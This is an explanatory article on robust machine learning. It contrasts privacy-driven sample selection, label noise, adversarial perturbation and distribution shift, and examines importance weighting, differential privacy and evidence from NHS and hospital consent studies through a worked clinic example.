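# Privacy-driven sample selection, label noise, adversarial perturbation and distribution shift: how the threats differ and which defences address them

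## The four threats and the setting they share

Robust machine learning studies how to keep a model accurate when its data differ from what its designers assumed. Sample selection bias can arise when people withhold their records for privacy, so that the data describe only those who agreed to take part. Label noise occurs when clerks, doctors or sensors make mistakes, so that some of the recorded answers are wrong. An adversarial perturbation is a slight change that an attacker makes to an input to cause an error. Distribution shift can occur when the world changes after training, so that the model meets a different mix of cases from the one in its training data. Each problem has its own literature and defences, but all four can be described in the notation of ordinary supervised learning.

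### Learning from labelled records

Supervised learning starts from records that pair features, x, with a label, y. In medicine, x might be a patient's test results and y whether the patient is ill. A model f turns the features into a prediction f(x), and a loss function ℓ(f(x), y) measures how bad that prediction is. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate.

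A designer wants a low average loss over the target population, meaning the people or cases on which the deployed model will run. Write Q(x, y) for the distribution of features and labels in that population. The average loss under Q is the model's risk in use, and nobody can compute it in advance, because the future cases have no labels yet. Training therefore minimises the average loss over the n records in hand:

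(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation. If the records are drawn independently from a training distribution P(x, y), the average for any fixed model converges to the risk under P as n grows. It estimates the risk in use only if P and Q are the same. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, point out that empirical risk minimisation implicitly assumes this, and that most real applications violate the assumption. Collecting more records from P does not help, because a larger sample only makes the estimate of the risk under P more precise.

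A hypothetical clinic has a target population of 10,000 patients. A blood test finds a marker in 2,000 of them, and 1,200 of those carriers are ill (60%). Of the other 8,000 patients, 400 are ill (5%). The clinic trains a model to estimate each patient's risk of illness from the marker and refers to a specialist anyone whose estimated risk exceeds 50%. With sound data, the model estimates the risk at 60% for carriers and 5% for everyone else, so the clinic refers only the 2,000 carriers. These include 1,200 of the 1,600 ill patients and 800 people who are well. The 400 missed patients and 800 unnecessary referrals add up to 1,200 mistakes, the fewest that any rule based on the marker alone can make.

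### Where each threat enters

Each member of the target population has an indicator s, equal to 1 if the person's record reaches the training data and 0 otherwise. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) writes the training distribution as P(x, y) = Q(x, y | s = 1), the population distribution among the people included. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) recovers the target population by summing over both values of s, so that it covers included and excluded people. Sample selection bias arises when some records are more likely to be included than others. In privacy-driven selection, refused consent, opt-outs, erasure requests or blocked data collection set s to 0. At the clinic, carriers of the marker might refuse the use of their records more often than other patients do.

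With label noise, everyone stays in the data, but some of their labels are wrong. The training set contains a recorded label ỹ, which may differ from the true label y, and a transition matrix T gives the probability that an example from one class is recorded as another. The clinic's data would have label noise if its doctors missed some cases and recorded ill patients as healthy.

*Subtract the Corruption* (2025) uses a more general notation that also covers hostile changes to the training data. In it, κ(x′, y′ | x, y) is the probability that a clean pair (x, y) becomes the corrupted pair (x′, y′). For label noise, x′ always equals x. For a planted trigger, a form of poisoning (the deliberate alteration of training records), the attacker adds a pattern to the input and sets the label to a chosen class. The notation doesn't represent intent, so accidental and deliberate label errors can have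 the same κ.

Adversarial perturbation happens after training, when the data and the model may both be sound. Someone adds a small change δ to an input, so that the model scores x + δ while the true label is still y. In *Recent Advances in Robust Machine Learning*, Sugiyama (2021) describes an adversary who picks the point with the greatest loss within a small ball around the original input. At the clinic, someone who wants a patient kept off the referral list could change a blood reading just enough that a carrier's record shows no marker. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call such attacks evasion. They classify attacks by stage, separating evasion, which happens once the model is in use, from poisoning, which happens during training.

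Distribution shift usually means that Q changes after the designer has sampled from P. The clinic's records may be complete and correct for last year, but an outbreak or a new treatment may since have changed how many patients are ill.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A joint distribution can be factored as P(x)P(y | x) or as P(y)P(x | y). The standard kinds of distribution shift differ in which factor stays the same.

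In covariate shift, the distribution of the features changes but the distribution of the outcome given the features does not, so P(x) ≠ Q(x) but P(y | x) = Q(y | x). This would happen if the clinic took on a district with many more carriers, but 60% of carriers were still ill. In label shift, the distribution of the outcome changes but the distribution of the features given the outcome does not, so P(y) ≠ Q(y) but P(x | y) = Q(x | y). This would happen if the illness spread, but 75% of ill patients and about 9.5% of well patients still carried the marker. The distribution of the outcome given the features can also change, so that P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x), as when a treatment cuts the share of carriers who fall ill.

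These kinds of shift can overlap. Label shift usually changes P(y | x) as well: when an illness becomes more common, a patient with the same test result is more likely to have it. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a cough, which is weak evidence of pneumonia in normal times but much stronger evidence during an epidemic, although the disease produces the same symptoms throughout.

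They also show why the kind of shift matters. Suppose a hospital trains a pneumonia model in August on chest X-rays, 0.1% of which come from pneumonia patients. In January the same model flags 5% of the week's X-rays. Since the model is unchanged, the X-rays must be different. Under covariate shift, the model's estimates still hold and 5% is about right. Under label shift, the model still relies on the August base rate and underestimates the chance of pneumonia in doubtful cases, so the true figure is probably above 5%. X-rays without diagnoses may not be enough to tell which shift has occurred. Lipton and colleagues conclude that correction is impossible without some assumption about what P and Q have in common. For a designer who has only old labels, the hardest case is a change in the outcome given the features. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024)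 attributes the difficulty to the training data, which may offer little information about the new relationship.

The terms for selection and for shift overlap in a way that causes real trouble. Lipton and colleagues treat "sample selection bias" as another name for covariate shift. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, likewise define what they call individual selection bias by the two equations of covariate shift. That is correct for some selection and wrong for the rest, as one line of Bayes' rule makes plain:

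P(y | x) = Q(y | x) × Pr(s = 1 | x, y) / Pr(s = 1 | x)

In selection on observables, inclusion depends only on recorded features, and the fraction equals 1. The link between marker and illness then still holds among the people included, and the result is covariate shift. In selection on unobservables, inclusion depends on the illness itself or on something unrecorded that is associated with it. The fraction then generally differs from 1, and the data give the wrong risk for carriers even though every record is accurate. A privacy refusal can lead to either kind of selection, and the remaining records are not enough to tell which.

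### Sugiyama's list

Masashi Sugiyama directs the RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project, a Japanese research institute, and has set these threats side by side in a series of talks. On 13 October 2021, Sugiyama (2021), in *Robust Machine Learning for Reliable Deployment*, listed four headings:

- data bias, from changing environments and privacy;
- insufficient information, from weak supervision (training on partial labels such as "not class 1");
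- label noise, from human error and sensor error;
- attack, by adversarial noise and distribution shift.

Privacy was added later. A September 2020 talk with the same title, *Robust Machine Learning for Reliable Deployment* (2020), has "sample selection bias" where privacy later appeared. In November 2024, Sugiyama (2024) described the connection in *Machine Learning under Distribution Shifts* as "sample selection bias due to privacy concerns". The slides state this causal link but don't measure it, so other evidence is needed to estimate how much bias privacy choices produce.

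The 2021 list includes distribution shift twice, as changing environments under data bias and by name under attack. Both placements are right, because the first classifies shift by its cause and the second by what the designer assumes about it. Shift can happen without anyone intending a model to fail, as when seasons change or populations age. But a designer who cannot tell which change is coming may plan as though an opponent will choose it. Hu and colleagues describe a game in which an adversary moves the test distribution, within set limits, to wherever the expected loss is highest, and the learner then minimises that loss. The adversary is a mathematical device that can represent natural changes as well as deliberate ones.

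Real attackers also cause distribution shift. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of models that alter the data they later receive, points out that an attacker who crafts inputs against a deployed model creates a new data distribution that depends on the model. Sugiyama, in *Importance Weighting for Adaptive Learning under Distribution Shifts*, counts changes in user behaviour among the ordinary causes of shift. These changes fall between deliberate attacks and natural causes such as weather, since people who learn what a model rewards may adapt to it for their own benefit without wanting to break it.

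Label noise also overlaps with distribution shift. Sugiyama's 2024 slides class it as a type of distribution shift, since noisy labels make the recorded relationship between x and y differ from the true one. If distribution shift means any difference between P and Q, every threat here qualifies. To decide what to do, a designer therefore needs to know how the two distributions came to differ, not just that they do.

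### Correcting a known process, or preparing for the worst

Sugiyama's talks also divide the possible responses by whether the situation is "expectable". If it is, the designer models the corruption explicitly and corrects the solution for it. Otherwise, the designer prepares for the worst case or has the system hand difficult inputs to a human.

*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) states precisely when the first approach works. A corruption process is "reconstructible" if a designer who knows it can convert a loss on clean data into a loss on corrupted data that has the same average. Label noise is reconstructible in all but a few pathological cases, so a clinic that knew how often its doctors missed the illness could allow for the missed cases without identifying those patients. Importance weighting is the equivalent correction for sample selection bias. It counts each training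 record in proportion to how under-represented similar records are.

Distributionally robust optimisation takes the second approach. It minimises the worst average loss over a chosen set of distributions. It requires a limit on how far the distribution can change, but not an account of how the change will happen.

Sugiyama (2022), in *Robust Machine Learning from Weakly-Supervised, Noisy-Labeled, and Biased Data*, identifies a weakness in each approach. Any error in the model of the corruption carries over into the corrections. Worst-case training tends to be too conservative, giving up accuracy on ordinary cases to guard against changes that may never happen. Human support is hard to fit into systems that must respond immediately. Sugiyama expects intermediate methods, which use partial knowledge of the corruption process, to have the most practical value.

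How much a designer can know differs from threat to threat.

| Threat | What changes | Training or use | Does anyone choose the change to do harm? | Can the designer know the process? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-driven selection | Whose records are present (s) | Training | No; people withhold data for their own reasons | Partly: yes if refusals follow recorded features, seldom if they follow the outcome |
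| Label noise | The recorded label (ỹ in place of y) | Training | Usually not | Often, if error rates depend only on the true class; with difficulty if they vary with the features |
| Adversarial perturbation | The input (x + δ in place of x) | Use | Yes | Only its limits, such as the largest δ |
| Distribution shift | The target population (Q) | Between training and use | Usually not, though an attacker can cause it | Sometimes, given a sound assumption about which factor stays fixed |

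The last two columns are connected. A doctor's rate of missed diagnoses does not change in response to the clinic's model, so the clinic can measure the rate on a sample of patients and expect it to hold for a while. Vassilev and colleagues define white-box attacks as those in which the attacker knows the whole system, including the training data and, in the adaptive version, the defences. Because such an attacker can respond to the model, past attacks are a poor guide to future ones, which is why work on adversarial perturbation focuses so heavily on worst cases. Distribution shift does not fit neatly into either group. A designer with a few labelled cases from the new population may be able to model the change. Without them, even the kind of shift can be hard to identify, according to Sugiyama's 2024 slides.

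## How privacy choices decide who is in the training data

Privacy can change a training set in three ways. It can remove a whole record, as when a patient opts out. It can withhold one field, as when a patient stays in the clinic's data but keeps the marker result private. Or it can blur every record, as differential privacy does by adding random noise during training. Only removal is sample selection, because withholding and blurring keep everyone in the data (s = 1) but limit what the designer can learn from their records.

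### Withholding one field

Leaving a field blank can reveal something about a person. *I Prefer Not To Say* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2022) considers a health insurer that asks all applicants for basic details, such as age and state of residence, and offers them an optional fitness app. Because people who wear fitness trackers tend to exercise more, a model trained on these records can learn that people without app data cost more to treat. The insurer may then charge them more, although they never agreed to share anything about their fitness. In the experiments, the average prediction for people who withheld data could be almost 20% worse than their basic details justified.

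The remedy that Leemann and colleagues propose restricts what the model may use. Let b stand for the basic details, z for the optional field, and a for whether the person shared it (1 for yes, 0 for no). With squared-error loss, the prediction is:

- E[Y | b] if a = 0
- E[Y | b, a = 1, z] if a = 1

E[Y | b] is the average outcome for everyone with the same basic details, whether or not they shared the optional field. People who withhold z get the same prediction as if the insurer had never offered the app. Leemann and colleagues prove that no model obeying this restriction has a lower expected loss, and that the insurer never does worse on average than with the basic details alone.

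Suppose 1,000 of the clinic's 10,000 patients withhold their marker result, and 300 of those 1,000 are ill. An ordinary model would estimate their risk at 30%. Under the restriction, it would use 16%, the rate among all 10,000 patients. The restriction deliberately gives up the more accurate estimate to protect these patients' choice to withhold the result. This is attractive when a high estimate would raise a patient's premium, but much less so when it would get them an appointment with a specialist.

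### Blurring every record

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the result of a computation. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record, and a randomised training procedure M. The procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set O of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Ignoring δ, one record can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most about 2.7 when ε = 1 and about 148 when ε = 5. The term δ is a small allowance for failure, usually less than one divided by the number of records.

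The standard way to train a neural network with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. A record's gradient measures how its loss would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly, and training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. Each round of DP-SGD has four steps:

1. Draw a random batch of records and compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each one.
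2. Clip each gradient to a maximum length S by multiplying it by min(1, S/‖gᵢ‖).
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation proportional to S.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the parameters.

Clipping limits how much any one record can contribute, and the added noise obscures the clipped contribution. Each training round adds to the total privacy loss, ε, so the designer tracks the total and stops training at a chosen limit.

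This procedure can reduce accuracy more for small groups than for large ones. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) cut the number of handwritten 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500, so that a batch of 256 images held only two or three. Without differential privacy, the model recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. With DP-SGD at an ε of about 6.2, it recognised 77% of 8s and 98% of 2s.

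Clipping alone and noise alone each left accuracy on 8s at 93%, so most of the damage came from combining them. A model that has seen few 8s makes large errors on them, which produce long gradients. After 60 passes through the data, the average gradient for 8s still had a length of 110, compared with 11 for the common digits. The clipping limit was 1, so clipping removed nearly all of the correction that the 8s would have supplied, and the noise was about as large as what was left. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar gaps for darker-skinned faces, tweets in African-American English and rarer classes of animals.

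Later work has confirmed the effect, though not for every dataset. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) compared private and ordinary training on six datasets at ε = 5. Private training lowered overall accuracy on all six and widened the accuracy gap between groups on four. An earlier team had argued that the gap arises mainly because designers reuse settings, such as the learning rate, chosen for ordinary training. When Demelius and colleagues chose the settings afresh for private training, the gap narrowed on three datasets, but the increase caused by private training disappeared on only one of them. Choosing settings this way also reveals some information about the data, because the best settings depend on it. A variant of DP-SGD that rescales all gradients together to preserve their direction did not reliably help either.

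*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why private training raises the loss more for some groups than for others. It derives an upper bound on each group's loss in a simplified image classifier. The part of the bound due to privacy is inversely proportional to the group's share of the training data, so halving the share doubles that part. It also grows when the group's distinguishing features are weak compared with the noise. If the bound is a fair guide to real networks, opt-outs that shrink a group's share of the records also make private training raise the loss more for those who stay.

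Training on public data first can recover much of the overall accuracy. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) describes an early private fine-tuning attempt that reached 47.8% on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, at ε = 10. A later model, first trained on a much larger image collection, reached 81.1% at ε = 1. But Xu and Chen show that the benefit shrinks as the public data's features diverge from the private data's, so public training helps least the groups that the public data represent poorly.

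### Who goes missing

Researchers can rarely study the people who leave a dataset, because their records are no longer in it. England's National Health Service (NHS) publishes counts of patients who opt out of having their data used for research and planning, which gives a partial view. In May 2021 the UK government launched a plan for a central database of family doctors' records, and campaigners urged people to opt out. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, counted 1.34 million new opt-outs between the end of May and the end of June. The share of patients who had opted out rose from 2.77% to 4.97%.

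| Group | Opted out, end of May 2021 | Opted out, end of June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 0–9 | 1.25% | 1.38% |
| Aged 30–39 | 3.15% | 6.37% |
| Aged 40–49 | 2.89% | 6.04% |
| Aged 70–79 | 4.04% | 5.48% |
| Aged 90 and over | 2.53% | 2.77% |
| Women and girls | 3.02% | 5.53% |
| Men and boys | 2.51% | 4.41% |

In May 2021, people in their 70s were the most likely to have opted out, but a month later people in their 30s were. The earlier pattern had been in place for years. *The challenge of opt-outs from NHS data* (Piel, Parkes and colleagues, 2018) reports opt-out rates of 3.8% for outpatients in their 70s and 2.5% for those in their 20s, from hospital data for 2015–16. Rates also differed by ethnicity, at 4.6% for Black patients, 2.9% for white patients and 1.9% for Asian patients. An estimate made in May 2021 of who was missing would have been wrong by July. The surge did not reverse,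 and in January 2024 the overall rate was 5.40%.

Opt-out rates varied more by place than by age or sex. By the end of June 2021 they ranged from 2.31% in Doncaster to 11.35% in Oldham, with no clear link to local deprivation. Some of this variation may not reflect patients' choices. Piel and colleagues found practices with thousands of patients and opt-out rates above 90%, and doubted that all those patients had asked to opt out.

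The NHS counts cover age, sex and place, but not diagnosis, so they can't show whether people with a particular illness opt out more than others of the same age and sex. The answer determines whether selection is on observables or unobservables. Two European hospitals have come closer to finding out by comparing the medical records of people who agreed to research use with those of people who did not.

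*REPRESENT* (Bosmani, Carboni and colleagues, 2023) studied 44,819 patients whom Geneva's university hospital had asked by post for consent. Only 23% signed and 6% refused. Another 64% never replied, which also kept their data out. Signers were older than non-responders (a median age of 54 against 44), sicker and more often Swiss. Of the patients with cancer, 40% signed, compared with 26% of those without. Patients with dementia were an exception, as only 20% of them signed. Hospital policy barred the researchers from using the records of patients who refused, so nobody knows how they compare.

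If the clinic's ill and well carriers consented at the same rates as Geneva's patients with and without cancer, the data would contain about 476 ill carriers and 206 well ones. The model would then estimate a carrier's risk at 70% instead of 60%.

In Utrecht the bias went the other way. Zondag, Groenhof and colleagues (2023), in *Asking informed consent may lead to significant participation bias*, followed 5,730 patients whom a university hospital had invited to join a study of cardiovascular risk. 2,378 consented, 1,907 declined and 1,445 did not respond. Those who declined were older than those who consented (a median of 71 against 63) and had a higher median ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease (12.7% against 9.0%). Training data drawn only from the consenting patients would have contained too few high-risk cases. Nearly half of those who declined came from the geriatric clinic, and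 the age gap shrank when Zondag and colleagues left that clinic out.

The two results are not strictly comparable, since the Geneva team compared signers with people who did not respond, while the Utrecht comparison was with people who refused. But the inconsistency also appears elsewhere. Bosmani and colleagues cite a review of 17 studies in which people who consented differed from the rest every time, in no consistent direction. A designer who knows only that many people withheld consent cannot tell whether the model will overestimate or underestimate risk.

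Opting out works differently online, where one person can look like several. Aridor, Che and Salz (2022), in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, studied a company that tracks visitors across travel websites and predicts who will buy. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, required such companies to ask for consent. Aridor and colleagues compared five European countries with the United States, Canada and Russia over the following weeks. The number of cookies (small files that identify a browser) fell by about 12.5%, while trackability, the share of identifiers that appear repeatedly on a website, rose by 8%.

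The 12.5% is measured in cookies, and one person may have had many. Before the law, someone who deleted cookies after each visit appeared in the data as many visitors who each came once. When that person opted out instead, those false visitors disappeared from the data, and the remaining histories became easier to follow. Another possible explanation is that occasional visitors opted out more often than regular ones. Aridor and colleagues favour the cookie-deletion explanation because advertisers began to bid more for the visitors who remained.

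The company's predictions did not become significantly worse, but this is weak evidence that opt-outs are harmless in general, because people who opted out also stopped seeing the company's advertisements. Its target population therefore shrank along with its training data. A hospital, by contrast, still treats patients who refuse research use of their records, so any model it deploys will be used on people who are missing from the training data.

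Authors, artists and website owners make similar privacy choices. A site that blocks the crawlers that gather text for AI removes all its pages, regardless of what their individual writers would have wanted. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* that people can also affect training data by changing what they create, or by not creating anything. Nobody can count works that were never made, such as photographs people decided not to take, the way the NHS can count its opt-outs.

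### How the request affects who shares

England lost about 5% of its patients' records and Geneva about 77%. One obvious difference among many is that England's programme treats silence as agreement, while Geneva's treats it as refusal. How an organisation informs people may matter too. *National data opt out programme* (Lewis and Hardelid, 2020) describes a scheme in Salford in which nearly 250,000 patients were sent letters about shared electronic records and fewer than 0.2% opted out.

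The way people are asked for their data also changes who shares it. Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023), in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, asked 5,028 Facebook users how much money they would accept for various parts of their data, and randomised the default and the range of prices on offer. People asked for 14–22% less when sharing was the default than when they had to opt in, and 37–53% less when the price list ran from $0 to $50 than when it ran from $50 to $100. The low list also raised the share of people who gave extremely high values, such as refusing to sell at any price, from 15.5% to 21.2%.

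Younger, poorer and less educated users tended to put a lower price on their data, and they also responded more to how the request was framed. A company that picks the request that yields the most data may therefore increase the share of people who were already over-represented. Once most of those people have joined, however, further recruits must come from the missing groups, so the bias does not always get worse. Lin and Strulov-Shlain estimate that switching from the request that collects the most data to the one that collects the least biased data would cut bias by 46.5% and the amount of data by 7.7% on average.

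### When disclosure changes behaviour

Telling people that their data will train an AI system can change what they do, even if nobody withdraws. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Participants who were told that their choices would train an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a summary from WashU, the researchers' university.

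When people act differently because they have been told they are observed, P(y | x) changes. This is not sample selection, because the same people are in the data either way. It is also not label noise, because the records correctly state what each person did. Importance weighting would not recover the choices they would have made if nobody had told them.

A follow-up study, *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), let participants decide whether to opt in to AI training and whether to read about how it would use their data. Most opted in, and most did not read the information. Those who opted in without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. Part of that gap may come from the kind of person who reads such notices. The 2024 experiments avoid this problem because the experimenters chose whom to inform.

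### Whether a few per cent can matter

An opt-out rate of 3% or 5% has little effect on a model if people opt out at random. Tazare and colleagues imagine a study of 10 million adults designed to detect a rise in a rare cancer from 1 to 1.22 cases per 100,000 a year. With complete data, the study has an 80% chance of detecting the rise. That chance falls to 78% if 5% of people opt out at random, and to 71% if 20% do.

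Missing people can distort the data more when their reasons for leaving are connected with the outcome, especially if the outcome is rare. Suppose a share q of people is missing and the rate among the rest is p. The true rate is (1 − q)p if none of the missing people had the outcome, and (1 − q)p + q if all of them did. The gap between these limits is q, however rare the outcome. If 5% of people are missing, the gap is five percentage points, which is a fifth of the rate for an outcome that affects 25% of people but five times the rate for one that affects 1%.

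Lewis and Hardelid made this calculation for maternity statistics. In Oldham, where 10.08% of patients had opted out by December 2018, the published rate of caesarean sections was 28.3%, but the true rate could have been anywhere from 25.5% to 35.6%. For babies with a very low birth weight, the published rate was 1.22%, and the true rate could have been anywhere from 1.1% to 11.2%. Even in Merton, where 2.74% had opted out, the published rate was 1.21% and the true rate could have been 3.9%.

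The upper limits are worst cases, which assume that every missing birth was of a very small baby. If mothers who opted out in Oldham had such babies at twice the usual rate, the true figure would be about 1.34%. So the objection is sound when the people who leave differ only moderately from those who stay, and the designer wants a population average. Opt-outs distort links between two conditions more easily. In another of Tazare and colleagues' simulations, anxiety and a rare cancer were unrelated, but a false association could appear when both affected the chance of opting out.

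Opt-outs by a few per cent of patients can also change a decision that depends on a threshold. Suppose a third of the clinic's 1,200 ill carriers refuse the use of their records and everyone else agrees. Those 400 refusals are 4% of all patients, a smaller share than has opted out in England. The data now contain 800 ill carriers and 800 well ones, so the model estimates a carrier's risk at 50%. This no longer exceeds the threshold, and the clinic refers nobody. Its mistakes rise from 1,200 to 1,600, and all 1,600 are ill patients whom it fails to refer. Such selective refusal is extreme, but it could not be detected from the overall opt-out rate.

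Testing the model on the remaining records would not reveal the problem either. The clinic would count 1,200 mistakes among those 9,600 patients, an error rate of 12.5%, barely above the original 12%. The true rate over all 10,000 patients is 16%.

The evidence on erasure has the same problem. Dam, Henzl and Klausner (2023), in *Delete My Account*, deleted records from four datasets to simulate requests under the GDPR's right to erasure, then trained four kinds of classifier on the rest. In some runs they made deletion twice as likely for people with a particular outcome, such as a high income or a malignant tumour. Deletions tied to the outcome did more harm than random ones, but the effect was mostly negligible until about 20% of the records had been deleted. However, they appear to have tested the classifiers on the reduced datasets. If so, the scores leave out many of the people the deletions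 would have harmed. They also had to invent the deletion patterns, because they found no research on who asks for erasure.

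## When missing people can be corrected for, and when they cannot

Importance weighting, which counts under-represented records more heavily, can sometimes correct for missing people without recovering their records. It requires some knowledge of who is missing, which is hard to get when people have withheld their records for privacy. It also generally fails when their reasons for withholding them are related to the outcome.

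### Weighting records by the chance of inclusion

The standard weight for a record with features x is

w(x) = Pr(s = 1) / Pr(s = 1 | x)

By Bayes' rule, the training distribution Q(x, y | s = 1) equals Q(x, y) × Pr(s = 1 | x, y) / Pr(s = 1). The average weighted loss among the people included is therefore

E[w(x) ℓ(f(x), y) | s = 1] = Σ Q(x, y) × ℓ(f(x), y) × Pr(s = 1 | x, y) / Pr(s = 1 | x)

where the sum runs over all combinations of x and y. If inclusion depends only on x, the last fraction equals 1, and what remains is the model's risk in the target population. For any fixed model, the weighted training loss is then an unbiased estimate of the loss in use. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* credits this result to Bianca Zadrozny, who published it in 2004.

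The result assumes that inclusion depends only on the recorded features. It also assumes that every kind of person has some chance of being included, because a chance of zero would mean dividing by zero.

When the features take only a few values, Cortes and colleagues estimate the chance of inclusion by counting. They divide the number of included people with features x by the number of such people in a sample of the whole population. This requires the missing people's features but not their labels. The designer can also drop the constant Pr(s = 1), because multiplying every weight by the same number does not change which model has the lowest loss.

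Suppose 40% of the clinic's marker carriers and 80% of its other patients consent to the use of their records, regardless of whether they are ill. The file then holds 800 carriers, 480 of them ill, and 6,400 other patients, 320 of them ill, so illness appears to affect 11.1% of patients instead of 16%. Without the constant, the weights are 1/0.4 = 2.5 for carriers and 1/0.8 = 1.25 for everyone else. Applying them gives 2,000 carriers, 1,200 of them ill, and 8,000 other patients, 400 of them ill, which matches the full population.

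The weights don't change whom the clinic refers. Carriers in the file still have a risk of 60% and other patients a risk of 5%, so a model that estimates each group separately gets both risks right without weighting. Weighting does correct the clinic's estimate of the model's error rate, from 8.9% (640 mistakes among the 7,200 patients in the file) to the true 12%.

Weighting changes the fitted model when the model is too simple to fit every group and must trade one group's errors against another's. If the model can represent the true relationship, unweighted training is more efficient. Hidetoshi Shimodaira drew this distinction in 2000, as Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*.

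A designer can also weight the errors in cross-validation, which compares models by training each on part of the data and testing it on the rest. In theory, this gives an almost unbiased estimate of the loss in use. However, the survey cites experiments in which the estimates were consistently too low for models trained with weights.

When the missing people's features are unavailable, official statistics can sometimes replace them. Takada and Izumi (2025), in *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics*, used records from Japan's largest private employment agency to estimate how many people get a pay rise of more than 10% when they change jobs. The government publishes this figure 6 to 13 months late, while the agency has its data immediately. But the agency handles fewer than 5% of job changes, and its clients are unrepresentative. In late 2018 their average age was about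 31, compared with 40 for all full-time employees who changed jobs, and 79% had a degree, compared with 35%.

Takada and Izumi used individual records from earlier government surveys to learn how the agency's clients differed from other job changers, and weighted the clients accordingly. They report that the results were accurate enough for a preliminary release. The method assumes that pay rises depend on the recorded features in the same way for everyone. This is questionable because employers will pay a fee to hire the agency's clients, and age and education may not explain why. Takada and Izumi could check their estimates against the official figures when these appeared, but a hospital that is not allowed to look at the records of patients who refused has no such check.

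### When a group almost disappears

Large weights make estimates less precise, because a few records then have a great influence on the result. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

This is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision. For the clinic's 7,200 records, it is 6,667, so the correction reduces precision only slightly.

If only 1% of carriers consent, the file holds 20 carriers and 6,400 others, and each carrier has a weight of 100. The effective sample size falls to 476 out of 6,420 records. The weighted estimates are still unbiased, but 20 people represent 2,000. If no more than 10 of the 20 are ill, which has about a 24% chance of happening, the estimated risk will not exceed 50% and the clinic will refer nobody. Weighting cannot prevent this because it adds no information about the carriers missing from the file.

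*A Short Survey* describes two ways to limit the weights. One raises each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. The other divides the target population's density by a mixture of the two densities, (1 − λ)P(x) + λQ(x), so that no weight can exceed 1/λ. Both make the estimate more stable but add bias, which can be large. If the clinic takes the square root of its weights, the effective sample size recovers to about 5,400, but the estimated prevalence is 6.5%, much closer to the unweighted estimate of 5.2% than to the true value of 16%.

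The weights are estimates, and Cortes and colleagues show how errors in them affect the model. They call a learning algorithm distributionally stable if a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the resulting model's loss on any record. For such an algorithm, the risks of two models trained with different weights differ by at most β × d, where d is the distance between the two sets of weights and β measures how sensitive the algorithm is to them. For the family of algorithms they study, β is inversely proportional to the strength of the penalty on complex models. A stronger penalty therefore limits the effect of errors in the weights, but it also makes the model less flexible.

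Another response is to use the model only on people who resemble those in the training data. Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, train one network to predict whether a patient would have been in the study and another to predict the outcome. The system predicts outcomes only for patients whom the first network accepts. In their tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data, this method outperformed existing corrections. However, the rejected patients get no prediction, and with 1% consent they would probably include the carriers, whom the clinic needs to refer.

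### Many features and large networks

Adding features makes it more plausible that inclusion depends only on the recorded features, but it also makes the weights more variable. Jiao and colleagues point out that a shift in a feature unrelated to the outcome still changes the weights. Suppose the clinic's patients live in two districts, 5,000 in each, with the same rates of illness and of the marker. If 80% consent in one district and 20% in the other, the file holds 5,000 records. Weighting by district cuts the effective sample size to 3,200 without correcting any bias, because district has no bearing on illness.

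Jiao and colleagues therefore train in three stages. They learn a shorter description of each record that keeps what is needed to predict the label, estimate the weights from these descriptions, and fit a weighted model to the descriptions. When the description keeps everything relevant, their upper bound on the excess loss shrinks faster as the data grow, at a rate that depends on the description's length rather than the number of original features. Across six datasets, the method had the highest average accuracy of the four variants they compared. But if the description leaves out something relevant, P(y | x) may no longer be the same in the two populations, and weighting will not correct the difference.

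Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton found in 2019 that weighting the training records changed a large network's decisions early in training, but the effect faded as training continued. A large enough network can classify every training record correctly. With the usual loss functions, further training then mostly increases its confidence, and the boundary between the classes moves towards the position that leaves the widest margin to the nearest records. That position depends on where the records lie and hardly at all on their weights.

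The clinic's model cannot fit its data this way, because its inputs are identical for ill and well carriers. In networks that can, Byrd and Lipton found that penalising large parameters restored some of the weights' effect. The three-stage method reduces the harm from unnecessary weights, but its last stage still uses weighted training, so the weights' effect could also fade if the final model is large enough to separate all the records.

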